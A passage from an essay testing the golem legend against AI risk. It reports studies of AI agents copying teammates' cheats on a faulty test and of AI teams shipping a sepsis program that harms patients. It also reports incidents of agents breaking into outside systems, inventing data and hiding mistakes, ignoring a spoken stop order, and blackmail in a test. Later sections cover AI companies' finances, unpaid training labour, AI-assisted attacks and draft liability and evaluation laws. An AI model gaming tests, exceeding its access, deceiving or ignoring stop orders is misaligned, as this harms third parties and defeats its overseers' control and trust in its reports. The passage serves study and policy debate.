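| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour's cheat | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour's cheat | 44% |

Cheats spread even when the AI reviewer caught them. The reviewer approved only one of 172, yet about a third of the agents who then saw a cheat cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, since they often cited it in their reasoning. And because every correct program failed, a teammate's cheat showed the others a program that passed, and that program still passed after the reviewer rejected it.

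Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% still copied one that the system had already accepted. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

The 94% should not be generalized to all AI agents, because every figure in the table comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

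A team can also do harm when none of its members cheats. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, and even with perfect choices the average cost would be:

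(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the researchers could see which one the agents gave up. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different job.

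Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis job, but much less on the news job. An AI model read the records and identified the behaviours, so its errors could affect the result.

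The kitchen tale can't show this fault because it has only one golem. If the rabbi had three golems, one to fetch water, one to pour it and one to sweep, each could do its job perfectly while the barrel overflowed, because nobody had told any of them to watch it. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help the AI teams. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before handing out tasks. The study covers only Claude models, so teams built on other models might need different remedies.

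### What the record leaves out

Companies choose most of what the public learns about these incidents, and OpenAI's disclosure system is voluntary. After outside researchers published evidence that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Openness can also make a company look worse than its rivals. Of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes from public documents, Anthropic had published 21 itself and the other three came from OpenAI, but this does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often.

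These cases also don't show how often agents misbehave. The ratio of four serious incidents to 481 million records may make misbehavior look rarer than it is, because most of those agents probably never had the chance to reach an outside system. Public accounts also tend to lack the logs that investigators need to establish causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep records of an agent's activity and tools and provide them to investigators on request. METR is now investigating Anthropic's four incidents with access to the company's records and staff.

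Most of the break-ins happened in tests where companies had switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do, and many of the tasks called for hacking. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the security test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Still, nobody planned for the agents to reach real victims, whereas researchers built the blackmail test to provoke misconduct. The deleted emails at Meta also show that an agent can ignore its owner outside a test.

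Repeating the incidents safely is also difficult. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Researchers can't tell from that how the models would behave in real surroundings.

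In the table below, a prediction counts as missed if well-documented cases contradict it, even if other cases fit, because someone who relied on the tale would not have been looking for the contradicting cases.

| Prediction from the flooded kitchen | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without malice | Met | The agents broke into real systems to complete tests, and neither company reports a wish to hurt anyone |
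| A task pushed past its purpose | Met | OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer |
| One creature acting alone | Missed | Anthropic's models acted alone, but OpenAI's agents shared work and gave one another orders |
| No deception | Missed | Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, but OpenAI's models invented data and hid mistakes |
| A maker who soon notices | Missed | OpenAI and Anthropic found some cases only months later |
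| A stop that works | Undecided | Shutting down the tests worked and a spoken order failed, but nobody has had to stop a far more capable system |

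## Companies, workers and users that the story leaves out

In the Prague legend, Rabbi Loew makes the golem, decides when it rests and takes the name of God out of its mouth. The town's safety depends on his wisdom and on whether removing the name stops the golem. Someone who pictures AI this way will look for safety in a wise developer and a working off switch. But AI companies have competitors and investors, build their systems from other people's work and sell them to strangers, some of whom are criminals. These facts suggest remedies that the legend gives no reason to consider.

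### A maker with rivals and bills

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its filings show the pressures on a leading AI company. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months.

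At $17 billion a quarter, revenue would be $68 billion a year, and the commitments equal about thirteen years of that. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's share. To pay the rest, the company would probably have to grow a great deal more.

In the story, Rabbi Loew loses nothing by resting the golem every Friday, but a company that holds back its newest model for extra testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose a delay costs a company a tenth of its quarterly sales if its rivals don't delay, and nothing if they all wait. For Anthropic, a tenth would be $1.7 billion. Each company might release early even if they would all prefer that everyone test for longer. A wiser maker would not solve this problem, because a company that waits alone still loses the money, but a rule that binds all the companies at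 once could.

Anthropic appears to see its own position in much the same way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can improve their successors. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so rivalry also limits what the public can learn.

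This shows that caution takes money and time, a fact that is absent from the legend. It doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped a safety test to save either.

Governments feel a similar pressure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing regulation it considered burdensome. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The researchers describe a "lock-in" in which money already invested has to earn a return and promises have to come true.

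Regulation is still possible despite the race. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It adds that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Pehe's despair of controlling AI looks premature, since it rested partly on the American president's refusal to regulate.

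No single person at Anthropic fills the rabbi's role. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The seven co-founders' holding company will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Whether the company acts wisely will depend on its voting rules as well as on the character of the people involved.

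In October, Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably have made a dangerous model harder to block than it is today, and that business interests seemed to have won out over safety. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim is one critic, and companies do change their drafts. But the criticism is a good reason not to let any AI company write the rules for its own products, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful.

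### Where the clay comes from

Eleazar of Worms told golem-makers to use soil that no one had ever ploughed, so no one else could claim a share in the result for having worked it. AI companies, by contrast, train their models on text that other people wrote.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier based an early criticism of AI myths on this fact. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) uses the example of translation. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate with the help of two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead collected a huge number of human translations and had computers match new documents against them phrase by phrase. The results were rough but useful.

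Slang and current events change daily, so translation services constantly need new examples. Lanier said that companies took these from millions of translators without their knowledge and without paying them, even as translators' pay fell. Because the services could not work without the translators, he rejects the comparison people sometimes make between such workers and the makers of buggy whips, whose product nobody needed any more.

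He thinks the myth of an artificial creature makes all this easy to overlook. If a service has a name and a personality, its users credit the creature with the work. He compares this to telling people to build pyramids for a god when the benefit goes to an elite. He has Frankenstein in mind, but the golem fits his argument at least as well, since its maker needs only earth and holy letters.

Lanier also called AI "a fake thing", which is hard to defend now that AI agents have broken into companies' systems without anyone telling them to. His point about labour doesn't depend on that claim. For instance, people wrote the books that Meta used to train LLaMA.

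His account of who supplies the examples needs updating. Other models generated the stories about well-behaved AI that Anthropic used in training, and software can score a model's code without a human example. It is also harder now to decide whom to pay, because a chatbot's answer about golems may draw on thousands of pages, whereas a translated phrase might match one translator's sentence.

Lanier disagrees with people who say that contributors get their reward in free and cheap services. He argues that a civilisation needs formal economic benefits as well as informal ones, and that a translator cannot pay rent with free translations. Whether or not he is right about the remedy, the dispute is about wages, copyright and bargaining power. Someone who imagines that a clever maker created the system from nothing has no reason to raise these issues.

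### People who give harmful orders

The Prague golem obeys only its maker, so if he is good, a more obedient golem makes the town safer. That reasoning fails for an AI product that anyone can use, because a model that follows every user's instructions also follows those of thieves.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

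In these attacks a person wanted the harm, unlike in the accidents where agents exceeded their instructions. More obedient agents would not help. An off switch would help only sometimes, because a company can close a stolen account but cannot switch off an open model on an attacker's own computer.

The centre also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A hospital, for example, can install software updates promptly and limit what each employee's account can access. Potential victims can therefore do much to protect themselves, unlike the people of Prague in the story, who have to wait for the rabbi to stop the golem.

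### Losses without a rampage

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

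The report names AI only as a possible cause. Employers might also have hired too many office workers just after the pandemic, or moved some of the work abroad. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption, but it doesn't show the cause.

If AI is partly responsible for graduates' trouble finding work, the golem story is a poor guide to that harm, because there is no visible monster and no single moment when somebody should stop it. A graduate who sends out two hundred applications and gets no offer cannot tell whether a machine now does the job she would have had. Governments would first need hiring statistics good enough to separate AI's effect from other causes, and might then consider retraining, unemployment insurance or changes to labour law.

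Lanier described another gradual loss, this one involving recommendation systems. A recommendation system studies what people choose and uses this to make suggestions to others. As more people follow its suggestions, their choices increasingly reflect earlier suggestions, and the company can no longer tell how much it is measuring taste and how much it is manipulating it. An independent check would require people whom the system had never influenced. Lanier called the result "mass incompetence" and contrasted it with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

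### Remedies in the SAFE AI Act

A draft US law shows how different the remedies look once these facts are considered. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. "No industry gets to police itself," one of the three says in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

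Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Internal use matters because most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. AI companies need inspectors far more than a rabbi with one golem does, because they have enormous numbers of agents and good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

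The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, people who neither made the model nor agreed to use it. In the tale, the overflowing barrel floods the rabbi's own house, so he already has a strong reason to be careful. A company whose agent damages a stranger's computers may lose little unless the law makes it pay. The provision seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face well, but it fits a criminal's deliberate attack less obviously, because the person giving the orders intended the harm.

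The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has published two model bills on liability for American states. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the company was careless. The institute objects that the evidence is held inside the company's laboratories, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller businesses. It proposes strict liability, which already applies to activities such as blasting. If an explosion cracks a neighbour's wall, the blasting company must pay however careful it was.

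The second bill, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), treats the developer as a manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the model. It also allows joint and several liability among the businesses involved. A shop harmed by a faulty AI bookkeeper could collect the full sum from either the model's developer or the firm that sold the bookkeeping service, and those two would divide the cost between themselves. The legend has only one culprit, so the question of how to divide liability doesn't arise.

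Liability can make a company more careful, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and a court can't compensate the dead. Inspection before release matters more for harms of that size, but evaluators may not know which fault to look for, and some models can already detect when they are being tested.

The draft's provision on speed is the most relevant to the problem of rivalry. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If CAISI imposed such limits on every leading company, none would lose customers to a less cautious American competitor, though foreign companies would remain outside the rule. This provision is also the closest to a golem tale. A similar rule might have helped Rabbi Eliyahu's household by limiting how much the golem could grow before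 somebody checked that its forehead was still within reach.

The draft also has a stop word, an emergency order to halt a model, which a government official would issue rather than the model's maker. These orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. The companies could look very different by then, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the 12 months to September.

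The draft provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe address dangerous models. Even if they worked well, they would leave much of the AI business unchanged. They would not compensate translators or help graduates find their first jobs. Addressing those problems would require copyright law, labour law or public spending.

After an alarming event, legislators do look for a way to shut AI down, like the word that stops a golem. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The break-in is enough to explain the bill, even if folklore had no influence on it.

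By September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies was asking the Senate for much more. Its letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation posted online (ARI, 2026), calls for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. All three main bills in Congress in December would set up evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. Stories about runaway machines evidently did not limit these people to asking for an off switch. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find a recurring "off switch" in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning about superintelligence, alongside its call for international regulation.

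Comparing AI to a golem may still lead people who know little else about AI to think only of a kill switch like the one Rosen recommends, though no experiment has tested this.

### Whether the plot has room for them

A story can leave things out and still be useful, just as a fire drill is useful even though it doesn't teach anyone who will pay for the damage. The golem story's omissions matter when people use it to decide what to do about AI. They matter more if they are systematic, meaning that the plot has no room for the missing feature, so every faithful telling will leave it out. A better storyteller can fix other omissions by adding what is missing.

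One way to check is to add each feature to the tale and see whether it still works.

| Missing feature | Can the tale include it? | How far golem writers have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Rival makers | Not easily, since the Prague ending depends on there being one golem | Wiener and Pehe discuss rival powers, but outside the plot |
| People whose work goes into the system | Not in Eleazar's ritual, which requires unploughed soil, but the Prague rabbi could take a potter's clay without paying | None of the versions described here does this |
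| Users who mean harm | Yes, if somebody other than the maker can give orders | The rabbi's wife borrows the golem, and in the Czech film anyone who inserts the shem commands it |
| Slow losses | Yes, since the golem does chores that a servant might have done for wages | The Jewish Journal warns that machines will gradually impoverish human life |

Rivalry would make the golem legend a good story about AI, but it is the hardest element to add because the ending would have to change. If a rabbi in the next town also has a golem, Prague may still be in danger after Loew takes the name out of his own golem's mouth. He might even put off his golem's Sabbath rest because he fears the other one.

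The other omissions depend mostly on which version is told and how the teller uses it. The baker in the Czech film already uses the golem to run a business, and Moskovitz extends the blame to shareholders and employees while keeping the comparison. "Systematically" is therefore too strong for the golem tradition as a whole, though it is fair for the Prague ending and rival makers.

Writers on AI might still habitually leave out competitors, unpaid contributors, criminal users and gradual losses. To find out, someone could count how many articles that compare AI with the golem mention any of these, and do the same for articles about AI risk that never mention a golem.
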